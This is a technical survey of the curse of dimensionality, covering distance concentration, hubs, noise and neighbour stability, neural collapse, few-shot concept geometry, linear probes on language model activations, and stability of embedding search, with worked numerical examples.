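Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, pointed out that many publications confused the loss of contrast between distances with the presence of features irrelevant to how the samples are grouped. Either problem can occur without the other.

To separate the two, they generated data sets with 10 to 640 features. Most had 10,000 samples in 100 clusters of about 100 each. In a relevant feature, each cluster had its own mean, between 0 and 1, and its own standard deviation, between 0.05 and 0.8, so the clusters overlapped heavily. An irrelevant feature was uniform noise between 0 and 1. In one series every feature was relevant, and in another only the first ten were.

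Contrast fell in both series as features were added. To test whether a query's nearest neighbours still came from its own cluster, Houle and colleagues ranked all samples by distance from the query and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random member of the query's cluster is closer to the query than a random sample from another cluster. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 640 features, the clusters were easy to separate when all features were relevant, but the average AUC was below 0.6 when only ten were.

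The design of the data explains the difference. If the means and standard deviations are uniformly distributed over their ranges, each relevant feature makes the squared distance between clusters larger than the squared distance within a cluster by an average of 0.063.

| relevant features, out of 640 | average gap in squared distance | standard deviation of the difference between two squared distances | estimated AUC |
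|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 7 | 0.53 |
| 640 | 40 | 26 | 0.94 |

The gap grows in proportion to the number of relevant features, while the noise grows only as the square root of the total number of features. So adding relevant features improves the ranking even though it reduces the contrast.

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, also objected to grouping these problems under one name. Their tutorial from the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, illustrates the point with 100,000 standard Gaussian samples and one artificial outlier, placed two standard deviations from the mean in every feature. The outlier is hard to detect from any single feature, since about one ordinary sample in 22 is at least as extreme. But with d = 100 features, its squared distance from the mean is 400, while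 the squared distances of ordinary samples average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The outlier becomes easier to detect as d grows, even though the distances among ordinary samples concentrate. Zimek and colleagues concluded that concentration in itself is not the main problem.

They then kept d at 100 and replaced some of the outlier's values with ordinary random ones. With r relevant features left, the outlier's expected squared distance from the mean is 100 + 3r. The most extreme of 100,000 ordinary samples typically has a squared distance of about 172, so the outlier stands out from all of them only if about 24 or more features are relevant.

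Searching for the relevant features separately for each sample risks mistaking ordinary samples for outliers. At d = 1,000, a Gaussian sample has only a 6.7% chance of lying within three standard deviations of the mean in every feature. Almost every sample therefore looks like an outlier in some feature, and a search over many combinations of features will find such a feature.

Later work applied the same distinction to learned features. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) argues that neighbours among word embeddings remain meaningful because nearly all of the embeddings' dimensions are relevant. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) instead argues that adding dimensions to embeddings need not be a concern because the data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. That would preserve the contrast between distances, but the remaining directions might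 still be unrelated to the classes.

### Rankings, thresholds and shared neighbours

Houle and colleagues also distinguished k-nearest-neighbour queries, which return the k closest samples however far away they are, from range queries, which return every sample within a fixed distance. Concentration harms range queries most. In the running example at d = 1,000, a radius of 42 around a typical query contains about one in 1,000 samples of its class, while a radius of 47 contains more than 99%. The right radius also changes with d, so a value chosen for one set of features won't work for a set of a different size.

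If the ranking is informative, it can also be used to build a better measure of similarity. The shared-neighbour similarity of two samples is the fraction of their s nearest neighbours that they share. Suppose that 60 of each sample's 100 nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster of 100, and that the other 40 are spread at random over the remaining 9,900 samples. Two members of the same cluster then share about 36 neighbours, while members of different clusters share fewer than one on average. The count is reliable because it combines many slightly informative comparisons, much as a vote over many neighbours does.

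In the experiments, this similarity ranked samples considerably better than Euclidean distance when the clusters were somewhat distinguishable. It worked best with s near the cluster size. It helped little when only ten of the 640 features were relevant, because the original neighbour lists contained almost no information.

Houle and colleagues found similar results on two sets of handwritten digits, where the best s was somewhat larger than the class size. The gain was minimal on 22,050 photographs of 205 objects, which Euclidean distance already separated very well.

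### Hubs

The calculation with 36 shared neighbours assumed that wrong neighbours are spread evenly over the data, but in high dimension they often are not. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, showed that a few samples, which they called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Engineers had already found hubs in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification, but had no general explanation for them.

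Let N_k(x) be the number of other samples that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average over a data set is always k. Radovanović and colleagues measured how unevenly the counts are distributed by their skewness,

E[(N_k − k)³] / s³,

where s is the standard deviation of the counts. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few samples have very high counts. The longer paper *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives these values for 10,000 random samples and k = 5, using Euclidean distance:

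| d | skewness, uniform data | skewness, Gaussian data | correlation of count with distance from the mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

The last column shows where the hubs are. In three dimensions, a sample's distance from the mean has almost no effect on its count. In 20 or more dimensions, samples closer to the mean have much higher counts.

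The mechanism follows from the cosine rule, ‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2⟨q, x⟩. When a query q is compared with samples x of its own Gaussian class, ‖q‖² is the same for every sample, so the squared distances vary only through ‖x‖², with variance 2d, and 2⟨q, x⟩, with variance of about 4d. A third of the variance therefore comes from the samples' own lengths, which are the same for every query, so a sample that is shorter than usual is slightly closer to everything. At d = 1,000, a sample whose length is two standard deviations below average is only about 2% closer to the others than a typical sample, but because distances concentrate, 2% is enough to move it far up the ranking. For 10,000 samples, k = 5 and very large d, a sample of average length has an expected count of about 0.3, while one that is two standard deviations shorter has an expected count of about 45.

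Radovanović and colleagues proved part of this for Gaussian data. They compared two samples whose distances from the mean differ by a fixed number of standard deviations, with neither sample farther out than average. Once d is large enough, the gap between their average distances to the other samples grows with d. If one sample is at the average distance from the mean and the other is two standard deviations closer, the gap approaches 1, which is about the standard deviation of the distances between samples.

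In a 1985 theorem by Newman and Rinott, the formation of hubs, samples that are the nearest neighbours of very many others, depends on whether the dimension d or the number of samples goes to infinity first. If d does, the chance that a given sample is any other sample's nearest neighbour goes to zero, while the variance of the number of samples that have it as their nearest neighbour grows without limit. A few hubs then account for nearly all the nearest neighbours. If the number of samples goes to infinity first, hubs disappear. Hubs also do not form in centred Gaussian data under cosine distance, because it ignores length and so no sample is more central than another.

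In the running example at d = 1,000, hubs account for much of the difficulty of nearest-neighbour classification. The squared length of a sample's noise has a standard deviation of 45, while the mean shift adds only 16 to the squared distance between classes. A wrong-class sample whose squared noise length is 0.36 standard deviations below average is therefore, on average, as close to the query as a typical sample of the right class. Hubs also cause nearest-neighbour classification to fail when one class is more spread out than the other, because the tighter class then supplies the hubs for both.

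### Hubs and labels in real data

Radovanović and colleagues measured hubs in 50 real data sets. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. Shuffling each feature separately, as François and colleagues had done, usually made the skewness much larger. In one set of handwritten digits with 216 features, it rose from 0.8 to 5.5. Real data often form several clusters, and hubs tended to lie near the centre of their own cluster.

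Keeping fewer principal components barely changed the skewness until only a small share of them was left. By then, the reduction could also have discarded useful information.

To connect hubs with classification, they counted how often a sample and its neighbour had different labels. They called these cases "bad" occurrences, even though both labels may be correct. The table gives the share of bad occurrences among the ten nearest neighbours for five of the data sets.

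| data set | features | classes | skewness | neighbours with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 29 | 0.28 | 80% |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 10 | 0.44 | 1% |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 2 | 1.97 | 5% |
| Newsgroup posts | 7,827 | 20 | 1.98 | 52% |
| Movie reviews | 11,885 | 2 | 8.80 | 40% |

Over all 50 data sets, the share of bad neighbours had a correlation of 0.85 with how badly the labels fit the clusters, measured as the share of same-cluster pairs that have different labels. Its correlation was −0.08 with skewness and 0.03 with intrinsic dimension, and the number of features did not predict it either. Bad neighbours occurred mostly when classes overlapped, in both low and high dimensions.

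The higher the intrinsic dimension, the more closely a sample's bad count tended to follow its total count, so a few hubs caused a larger share of the errors. Radovanović and colleagues therefore multiplied the votes of bad hubs by exp(−h), where h is the number of standard deviations by which a sample's bad count exceeds the average. At h = 3, a vote has 5% of its usual weight. This improved k-nearest-neighbour accuracy on the six data sets for which they report it.

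However, removing bad hubs altogether lowered the accuracy of support vector machines more than removing the same number of samples at random. This happened because bad hubs often lie near the boundary between classes, where a support vector machine needs its training samples.

Researchers disagree about how general hubs are. Low and colleagues, cited by Zimek and colleagues, argued that high-dimensional data need not have hubs and that low-dimensional data can have them. The exception for cosine distance supports their first claim.

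### When noise changes the nearer neighbour

In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) modelled each observed sample as a true position plus noise. They proposed calling distances meaningful, regardless of contrast, if each sample has the same neighbours with the noise as without it.

Take a query with true position x and two candidates at y and z, with y truly closer. Independent noise with variance σ² and fourth moment μ₄ is added to every coordinate of all three. The noise must be symmetric, and no single coordinate may dominate the true differences. The probability that y is still closer after the noise is added then approaches

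Φ( (‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖²) / √(2d(μ₄ + 3σ⁴) + 8σ²(‖x − y‖² + ‖x − z‖² − ⟨x − y, x − z⟩)) ).

The derivation works one coordinate at a time. Let a and b be the true differences from x to y and from x to z in that coordinate.

- The squared noisy difference from x to y has mean a² + 2σ² and variance 2μ₄ + 2σ⁴ + 8σ²a². For z, replace a with b.
- The two squares share the query's noise, which gives them a covariance of μ₄ − σ⁴ + 4σ²ab.
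- The second square minus the first therefore has mean b² − a² and variance 2μ₄ + 6σ⁴ + 8σ²(a² + b² − ab).
- Adding over the coordinates gives the numerator and the quantity under the root. The central limit theorem gives the normal distribution.

For unit Gaussian noise, μ₄ is 3. If x and y are both at one class mean and z is at the other, the formula becomes Φ(δ²/√(12d + 8δ²)), which is the accuracy found earlier for one training sample per class. The formula of Vandaele and colleagues extends this result to any three points, so it also applies to data without classes.

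If the true differences in individual coordinates stay bounded, the denominator grows like √d. The probability of choosing y over z then approaches 1/2 if the gap in true squared distance grows more slowly than √d, and 1 if it grows faster. For two classes, this threshold corresponds to δ growing like d^(1/4).

The theorem doesn't require the true distances to be large compared with the noise, which alone puts two samples about σ√(2d) apart. The measured distances can therefore be almost entirely noise and still almost always be in the right order.

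### Simulations up to 10,000 dimensions

To test the boundary, Vandaele and colleagues put x and y at the origin and set the k-th coordinate of z to k^(−1/α). The squared distance to z then grows like d^(1 − 2/α), or like √d when α = 4. They added uniform noise between −1.25 and 1.25 and repeated each setting 5,000 times. The simulated probabilities agreed with the predicted limits. The table gives values from their formula, along with the relative gap between the two typical noisy distances.

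| growth of the squared gap | relative gap, d = 100 | relative gap, d = 10,000 | y closer, d = 100 | y closer, d = 10,000 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^(1/3) (α = 3) | 5.4% | 0.3% | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| d^(1/2) (α = 4) | 8.6% | 0.9% | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| d^(3/5) (α = 5) | 11.5% | 2.0% | 91% | 99.4% | 100% |
| d^(2/3) (α = 6) | 14.1% | 3.3% | 94% | over 99.99% | 100% |

Contrast vanishes in every row, but the neighbours become random only in the first. For α = 5, the relative gap shrinks to about a sixth of its initial value while the error rate falls from 9% to 0.6%.

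The amount of noise affects the limit only if the gap grows exactly like √d, but it can have a large effect at any realistic d. If the noise in the α = 5 row were doubled, the probability at d = 10,000 would be 74%, and reaching 99.4% would take about seven billion features.

### Dimension reduction and clustering

Dimension reduction is a common remedy for noisy distances, so Vandaele and colleagues tested whether it works when nearest neighbours fail. They placed 25 evenly spaced points on the line from the origin to z, added noise, and tested whether six methods could recover the order of the points in one dimension. The methods were PCA, robust PCA, diffusion maps, Isomap, UMAP and an autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to compress data and reconstruct them. The last four can follow curved structures.

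For five of the six methods, the recovered order improved with d when α was above 4 and got worse when α was below 4, the same boundary as for the neighbours. The sixth method, the autoencoder, had trouble converging in training at large d, and its performance eventually fell even when α was above 4.

With α = 3 and 25, 50 or 100 points, performance always fell eventually, but for PCA, robust PCA and diffusion maps, a larger sample raised the peak and delayed the fall. The threshold for PCA explains the delay, because the variance along the line, relative to the noise, must exceed √(d/N), where N is the number of points. At α = 3 that variance grows like d^(1/3), so PCA works until d reaches a constant multiple of N³. Doubling the number of points should therefore allow about eight times as many features.

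Sample size had no clear effect on Isomap or the autoencoder at α = 3. UMAP got consistently worse with more points, at least with the settings used. A larger sample helped the autoencoder in a separate test at α = 5.

The clustering test used two groups of 25 points in up to 10,000 dimensions, with unit Gaussian noise. Spectral clustering, which groups samples using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, separated the groups perfectly at α = 5 and almost perfectly at α = 4. At α = 3, the clusters became increasingly meaningless as d grew. At d = 10,000, the three-point formula gives probabilities of about 90%, 75% and 61% for α = 5, 4 and 3 that a point is closer to a given member of its own group than to a given member of the other. Because clustering combines many of these comparisons, it can be perfect even when a tenth of them are wrong.

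These data sets are small and artificial, but Vandaele and colleagues also show gene-expression data from developing cells, with 1,770 genes. When they linked each cell to its five nearest neighbours, raw distances linked cells on separate branches of development, and distances in the first two principal components gave a cleaner picture. But they plotted both sets of links in those two components, which favours the second set. They acknowledge that their conditions are hard to check in practice, because nobody knows the true positions or which features are irrelevant.

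### A 1.6% difference that identifies the class

With a larger shift, the running example shows that contrast can be low while accuracy is high. Let d = 1,000,000 and δ = 251, which could be a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in every feature.

- Two samples of the same class are typically √2,000,000 = 1,414 apart.
- Two samples of different classes are typically √2,063,001 = 1,436 apart, which is 1.6% more.
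- With one training sample per class, the difference between the query's two squared distances has mean δ² = 63,001 and standard deviation √(12d + 8δ²) = 3,536.

The mean is almost 18 standard deviations above zero, so the nearest neighbour almost always has the right label. Even δ = 90 would be enough for 99% accuracy, although typical distances would differ by only 0.2%. By contrast, a nuisance direction with variance 10,000 gave the squared distances a relative spread of 129%, but nearest-neighbour accuracy was 50.1%.

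With 1,000 training samples per class, a typical query is about 1,411 to 1,417 away from the samples in its own class and 1,433 to 1,439 away from those in the other class. The relative contrast is 2%. By the standard of Beyer and colleagues, all 2,000 samples are nearly equally far away, but the nearest 1,000 are exactly those in the query's class.

### What a small relative gap still costs

The stronger claim is still made. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that contrast decays in the same way for standardised Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and concludes that retrieval by distance becomes less stable and less reliable. The decay alone does not show whether the nearest samples are the right ones. But the original warning still holds for two practical problems.

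The first is search. When all distances are nearly equal, an index can rarely rule out any group of samples, so it usually reads about as much of the database as a plain scan, as Kouiroukidis and Evangelidis (2011) note in *The Effects of Dimensionality Curse in High Dimensional kNN Search*. Approximate search is faster but needs a tight tolerance. In the example with a million features, a search that accepts any sample up to 1% farther than the nearest always finds the right class. With a tolerance of 2%, it may return almost any of the 2,000 samples. A larger database helps little, as *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) confirms.

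The second problem is measurement error. In the same example with one training sample per class, an independent random error of 1% in each computed distance would lower the accuracy from almost 100% to about 86%. Systematic errors can be worse. Suppose an instrument fault makes the noise in every class 1 sample 4% larger. The typical squared distance between two class 1 samples rises to 2,163,000, while that between a class 1 sample and a class 0 sample rises only to 2,145,000. Class 1 samples are now typically farther from each other than from class 0 samples, and the gap between the two squared distances is five times its standard deviation, so the nearest-neighbour classifier assigns practically every class 1 query to class 0.

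## 2020 to 2026: from raw features to features learned by neural networks

Whitening and metric learning apply one linear transformation to the features, whereas a neural network learns a long series of nonlinear ones from data. No transformation can raise the best possible accuracy, because any rule that uses the new features can also be applied to the old ones by transforming them first. But a transformation can make the class much easier to predict with a simple rule. In the running example at d = 1,000, suppose a network shrinks the noise tenfold in every direction perpendicular to the mean shift. The best possible accuracy stays at 97.7%, while the accuracy of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with one training sample per class rises from 56% to about 94.5%.

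To do this, the network has to learn the direction of the shift from its own training data. Learned features help most when that training set is large and the later task, which has few labels, depends on similar directions.

### Neural collapse

The last-layer features of a classification network are the numbers it computes just before its final linear classifier. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to these features when training continues after the network already fits practically every training label. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven sets of labelled images, and found four changes that they called neural collapse:

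- The features of all training samples in a class move towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of 96°.
- The weight vectors of the final classifier become proportional to the class means.
- The final classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

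At the end of this process, each class's training samples share a single point, and the C points are the corners of a regular simplex. The samples' overall effective dimension is C − 1, however many features the layer has. For ten equally large classes, squared distances have a relative spread of 33%, all of it due to class, and every training sample's nearest neighbours share its label. This is an extreme case of the clustered data that Beyer and colleagues identified as an exception to distance concentration.

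The last two changes follow from the first two. With fixed features and a squared-error loss, the best linear classifier is a version of Fisher's rule that uses the covariance of all samples together. Once features no longer vary within classes, this covariance comes only from the class means. These means form a regular simplex, so the variance is the same in every direction in which they differ, and correcting for it only rescales the weights. The score of class c for a feature vector h is then proportional to ⟨μ_c − μ, h − μ⟩, where μ_c is the class mean and μ the common centre. All the μ_c − μ have the same length, so the class with the nearest mean gets the highest score. Papyan and colleagues proved the same result for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches under the loss they used.

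They also found that test accuracy usually improved during this phase, rising in 18 of the 21 combinations of architecture and data set, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. In the other three it fell, by as much as 2.7 points for one network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each combination, they had chosen the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy at the end of training, which favours the final accuracy over the earlier one.

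### How to measure collapse

To measure the first change, Papyan and colleagues used

trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their centre, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. This quantity fell throughout training, including after the network had fitted the training labels. But it counts only variation along directions in which the class means differ.

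*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) instead divides the average squared distance of samples from their class means by the average squared distance of class means from the centre. This ratio includes variation in every direction.

The two measures can differ greatly. In the running example at d = 1,000, the class means lie 2 from their midpoint, so the first measure is (1/4)/2 = 0.125 and the second is 1,000/4 = 250. At d = 1,000,000, the first is still 0.125, but the second is 250,000. The first measure reflects what a linear rule could achieve if the shift were known, while the second includes the noise that makes Euclidean neighbours unreliable. Shrinking the perpendicular noise tenfold would leave the first measure unchanged but lower the second to 2.7 at d = 1,000.

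### New samples and new classes

Neural collapse would explain good test accuracy if new samples collapsed in the same way. Hui and colleagues distinguished a strong and a weak version of collapse on new samples. In the strong version, every new sample lands on the mean of the class that the best possible classifier would choose. This cannot hold in general, because then even the features of a network trained on only ten images would determine the best possible classification. The weak version only requires each new sample to land on one of the C points, even if it is the wrong one.

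Neither happened in their experiments. They trained networks for 80,000 steps on five image data sets. Variation on the training images became very small in most cases, although some networks kept a noticeable amount. Variation on the test images always stayed well above variation on the training images.

When the researchers raised the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, variation fell on the test images but rose on the training images. They stopped every run at the same small training loss, and expected variation on the training images to vanish at any sample size if training continued indefinitely.

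Collapse is not necessary for good accuracy either. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one pass through a large data set. These networks never fit their training labels exactly, but they can do as well on new data as networks that do.

The fourth change did carry over to new data. Papyan and colleagues found that the network's decisions on test images increasingly matched the nearest training class mean. This is consistent with the failure to collapse, because a test sample can be far from every mean and still be closer to one than to the others.

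Collapse can also destroy information needed for a later task. Suppose a network learns to separate two groups of five classes each, such as animals and objects, and all new samples collapse to two points. Its features then cannot distinguish classes within a group, so no classifier that uses them can exceed 20% accuracy on the ten original classes.

Real networks do not fully reach this state. Hui and colleagues trained one network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and another to tell animals from vehicles, saved copies during training, and then retrained each copy on the original classes. Copies that had collapsed more on the first task were less accurate on the second, but they had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

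In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 images of digits, earlier layers collapsed later and less than the last layer. This suggests that an earlier layer may keep variation that the last layer has lost.

### Four clusters that fixed features miss

A Gaussian problem shows more exactly what a network gains by learning its features. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) studied two classes, each with two clusters at opposite corners of a square in the plane of the first two features. If the noise has variance 1, the clusters of class 1 might have means (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and those of class 0 means (2, −2) and (−2, 2). All other features are only noise.

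Neighbouring clusters are 4 apart, like the classes in the running example. If the cluster means are known, the best rule gets the sign of each of the two coordinates right 97.7% of the time, and its overall accuracy is 95.6%. But both classes have the same mean, so the nearest-centroid rule and Fisher's rule do no better than chance. No straight boundary can exceed 75%, because it can put at most three of the four clusters on the right side.

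Refinetti and colleagues compared two ways of adding nonlinearity. The first is a network with one hidden layer of four neurons that learns all its weights. The second, a random features model, multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and trains only a linear classifier on top. With enough random features, this model is equivalent to a kernel method, which compares samples using a fixed similarity function.

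At any fixed distance between the clusters, the small network comes close to the best possible accuracy with a number of samples proportional to d. Random features and kernels need a number proportional to d² even to do better than guessing.

The fixed methods fail because each random feature mixes all d inputs. A cluster's position shifts the feature by only about 1/√d of its noise, and a smooth function is almost a straight line over such a small range. The random features are therefore nearly linear in the cluster means, so four clusters placed crosswise remain crosswise in the feature space, and a linear classifier still can't separate the classes.

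The class depends on the sign of x₁x₂, one of about d²/2 products of two features. With d training samples per class, a nearest-centroid rule applied to all of these products has an accuracy of about 78% at d = 1,000, 62% at d = 10,000 and 54% at d = 100,000. The accuracy falls even though the number of samples grows in proportion to d, because the number of products grows like d². A fixed method's features are chosen without using the labels, so they don't favour x₁x₂ over the other products, whereas training turns the small network's weights towards the four cluster means and away from the other directions.

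To derive this, Refinetti and colleagues tracked a few averages during training, mainly the overlap of each neuron's weights with each cluster mean. Their equations for how these averages change agreed well with simulations at d = 1,000. The derivation is not a full proof, and it assumes the network starts with some overlap with the cluster means. Random initial weights have an overlap of only about 1/√d, and the theory leaves out the time needed to increase it.

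The number of samples needed can also be large even when it is proportional to d. In one simulation with 1,000 features and eight neurons, the weights were best aligned with the cluster means after about 300,000 samples. Extra neurons did not improve the final accuracy, but they made training more likely to reach a good solution. If the distance between the clusters instead grows in proportion to √d, random features work too, because the nonlinear function then acts on large differences.

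### Learning a new class from a few samples

Networks are often more useful for classes that were not in their training data. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of objects and tested it on 1,000 new kinds. They kept the network fixed and told pairs of new classes apart by applying the nearest-centroid rule to its 2,048 last-layer features.

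| features | training images per class | average accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| pixels | 5 | 66% |
| untrained network | 5 | 56% |
| trained network | 1 | 92.0% |
| trained network | 5 | 98.6% |

The untrained network has the same architecture and number of features as the trained one, so the gain comes from training. Class labels are not essential for this gain, since networks trained without them, including one trained to match pictures with captions, also did well.

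Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule on queries from class a, when the other class is b. Let T_a and T_b be the total variances within the two classes, which equal trace(Σ) for each. With n training samples per class, accuracy is about Φ(SNR), where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is

½ × [ δ²/T_a + (T_b/T_a − 1)/n ] / √( 1/(n D_a) + V_b/n + V_a ).

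(The paper defines T_a as an average over directions, which does not fit its own formula for the effective dimension. Taking the total makes the terms consistent.) Each term describes one property of the features:

- δ²/T_a is the squared mean shift relative to the total variance within the class.
- (T_b/T_a − 1)/n is the bias against the class with more variance that Hall, Marron and Neeman had found for centroid rules.
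- D_a is the effective dimension of class a. The term 1/(n D_a) comes from random overlap between the query's noise and the errors in the estimated means.
- V_a measures how much the query varies along the direction of the shift. It equals ΔᵀΣ_aΔ/T_a².
- V_b is the corresponding quantity for class b, and affects the result only through the training samples.

The bias can greatly affect accuracy on real images. With one training sample per class, the rule was used to distinguish two flowers, the prairie gentian and the plumbago. It recognised 87% of the prairie gentian images but only 44% of the plumbago images, which is worse than guessing.

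The bias and two of the three noise terms shrink as n grows, but V_a remains because it measures variation in the query itself. In the running example, the noise from the training samples equals the query's noise along the shift at about 125 samples per class, and more samples beyond that bring little improvement.

### How well the formula predicts accuracy

For each pair of new classes, Sorscher and colleagues estimated these quantities from the network's features, computed the expected error, and compared it with the measured error. The two agreed closely over a wide range of accuracies, even though real classes are not Gaussian clouds. The formula also predicted errors from recordings of 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. With five training images per class, accuracy from those recordings averaged 84% over 64 synthetic objects. On the same objects, an older network reached 80%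 and a newer one 93%.

The formula above leaves out several smaller terms, which Kishida lists in full in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*. One comes from overlap between the noise in the two classes, and it is small when the classes vary along mostly different directions. For example, if each class varies along its own random selection of 35 out of 2,048 directions, this term is about 2% of the dimension term.

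In the running example, however, both classes have noise in every direction, and the omitted term equals the dimension term. At d = 1,000 with ten samples per class, the short formula gives an accuracy of 77%. Including the omitted term gives 71%, the value found earlier for the nearest-centroid rule. The short formula therefore describes networks well when their classes vary in different ways, but it overestimates accuracy when the classes share their noise.

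A rule can get most of the accuracy from a small fraction of the network's features. If it uses M randomly chosen features, the signal-to-noise ratio is divided by √(1 + D/M), where D is the effective dimension with all features. Sorscher and colleagues estimated D at about 35 in a trained network, so with 200 features the ratio is about 92% of its full value.

### Why a higher effective dimension helps here

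According to the formula, accuracy rises with the effective dimension D, whereas in the running example, adding features makes classification harder. The results differ because Sorscher and colleagues vary D while holding the ratio δ²/T constant, so the squared shift stays proportional to the total noise. In the running example, each new feature adds noise but no shift, so the ratio falls like 1/d.

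With one training sample per class and a squared shift fixed at half the total variance, accuracy rises from 65% at an effective dimension of 10 to 89% at 100 and over 99.9% at 1,000. As the dimension rises, the same total noise spreads over more directions, so less of it lies along any one direction, and the squared distances from a query to the training samples vary less around their averages. Distance concentration helps here by reducing random fluctuations that could hide a fixed relative difference.

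Sorscher and colleagues tracked how the shift, the noise and the effective dimension change together from layer to layer in several trained image networks. In the early layers, the effective dimension increased greatly and the noise along the shift fell. In the last few layers, the shift rose sharply relative to the noise, while the effective dimension fell again. Accuracy on new classes improved throughout the network.

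Brains may reach similar accuracy in a different way from neural networks. In the macaque recordings, the effective dimension was lowest in an intermediate visual area, whereas in the networks it was highest at that stage. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) used brain scans to estimate the same quantities in people. Differences in accuracy between brain areas came mainly from the distance between class means, whereas differences across most network layers came from the effective dimension.

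These results also show that neural collapse cannot be complete in a useful general-purpose network, because a network whose features all fell onto 1,000 points could not represent the variety within a new class. Sorscher and colleagues found that the new classes had nearly the same geometry as the 1,000 training classes, with a slightly smaller shift and slightly more noise in the direction of that shift. Accuracy on new classes also rose with the number of training classes. This fits the results of Hui and colleagues, whose networks learned only two broad classes before they had to distinguish finer ones.

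### Linear probes on language models

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information the activations contain. For example, researchers might record a language model's activations on true and false statements and look for a direction that separates the two. The Llama 3 activations that Chun and colleagues studied in 2025 have 4,096 features, so training a probe involves the same estimation problem as training the classifiers of earlier decades.

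A mean-difference probe is the nearest-centroid rule under another name, and a covariance-corrected probe is Fisher's rule. With unlimited data, the argument of Φ is

δ²/(2√(ΔᵀΣΔ)) for the mean-difference probe and ½√(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) for the corrected one.

In this limit, the corrected probe is never worse than the uncorrected one. They perform equally well when the noise has the same variance along every direction that contributes to the shift, and the corrected probe performs much better when part of the shift lies along a very noisy direction.

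The table shows the size of the effect for 4,096 features whose noise has variance 1 in every direction except one, where it has variance 100. The shift has length 4, with a component of 2 along the noisy direction. The accuracies are approximate and come from the nearest-centroid and Deev–Raudys formulas. The last column assumes the noisy direction is known and removed first.

| samples per class | mean difference | covariance-corrected | mean difference without the noisy direction |
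|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | covariance has no inverse | 73% |
| 2,500 | 65% | 74% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| unlimited | 65% | 96% | 96% |

The mean-difference probe stops improving early because its direction contains the noisy component even when the estimate is accurate. The corrected probe gives that component almost no weight, but it requires estimates of 8.4 million variances and covariances. Correcting only the strongest directions requires far less data. If the noise had unit variance everywhere, the full correction would only reduce accuracy, as it does in the running example.

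These calculations are for Gaussian data. Sorscher and colleagues observed this trade-off in image networks. Other common rules did no better than the nearest-centroid rule when each class had only a few samples. But their theory predicts that the nearest-centroid rule's error stays above zero however many samples are used, even when a linear boundary separates the classes.

Correcting for covariance does not help if the classes in the training data also differ in some other property. If the true statements are longer on average than the false ones, length becomes part of the estimated shift, as a batch effect does when each laboratory batch contains only one class. Both probes can then be accurate on statements like those in the training data but fail on statements where length and truth are no longer correlated.

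### Stability of embedding search

Many search systems store documents as embeddings and return those nearest to the query's embedding. In December 2025, Lakshman and colleagues asked why this works when the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They call a search problem stable if it keeps its distance contrast, in the sense of Beyer and colleagues, as the dimension grows. Neighbours can be informative even when a search problem is not stable in this sense.

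Lakshman and colleagues proved results for three kinds of search. In multi-vector search, each query and each document is a set of vectors, often one for each word or part of a word. The Chamfer distance is the sum of the distances from each query vector to its nearest document vector. They proved that the Chamfer distance preserves contrast if the individual vectors have enough contrast and two further conditions hold. Averaging over all pairs of vectors does not always preserve contrast. In their counterexample, every document contains the opposite of each of its vectors, so the similarities cancel and all documents are about equally far from the query.

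They checked the conditions on embeddings from ColBERT, a trained text model, using five collections of questions and documents. Even for the query with the least contrast, the farthest vector was 1.9 to 2.6 times as far away as the nearest, depending on the collection. These embeddings have a fixed dimension, so the check shows that current embeddings have contrast but not that embeddings with more dimensions would keep it.

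In filtered search, documents must also meet a condition, such as free shipping in an online shop. Lakshman and colleagues modeled this by adding a penalty to the distance of every document that fails the filter. They proved that a large enough penalty makes the search stable even if it was unstable before. In their experiment on 10,000 synthetic vectors of length 1, a penalty of 8.1 was enough.

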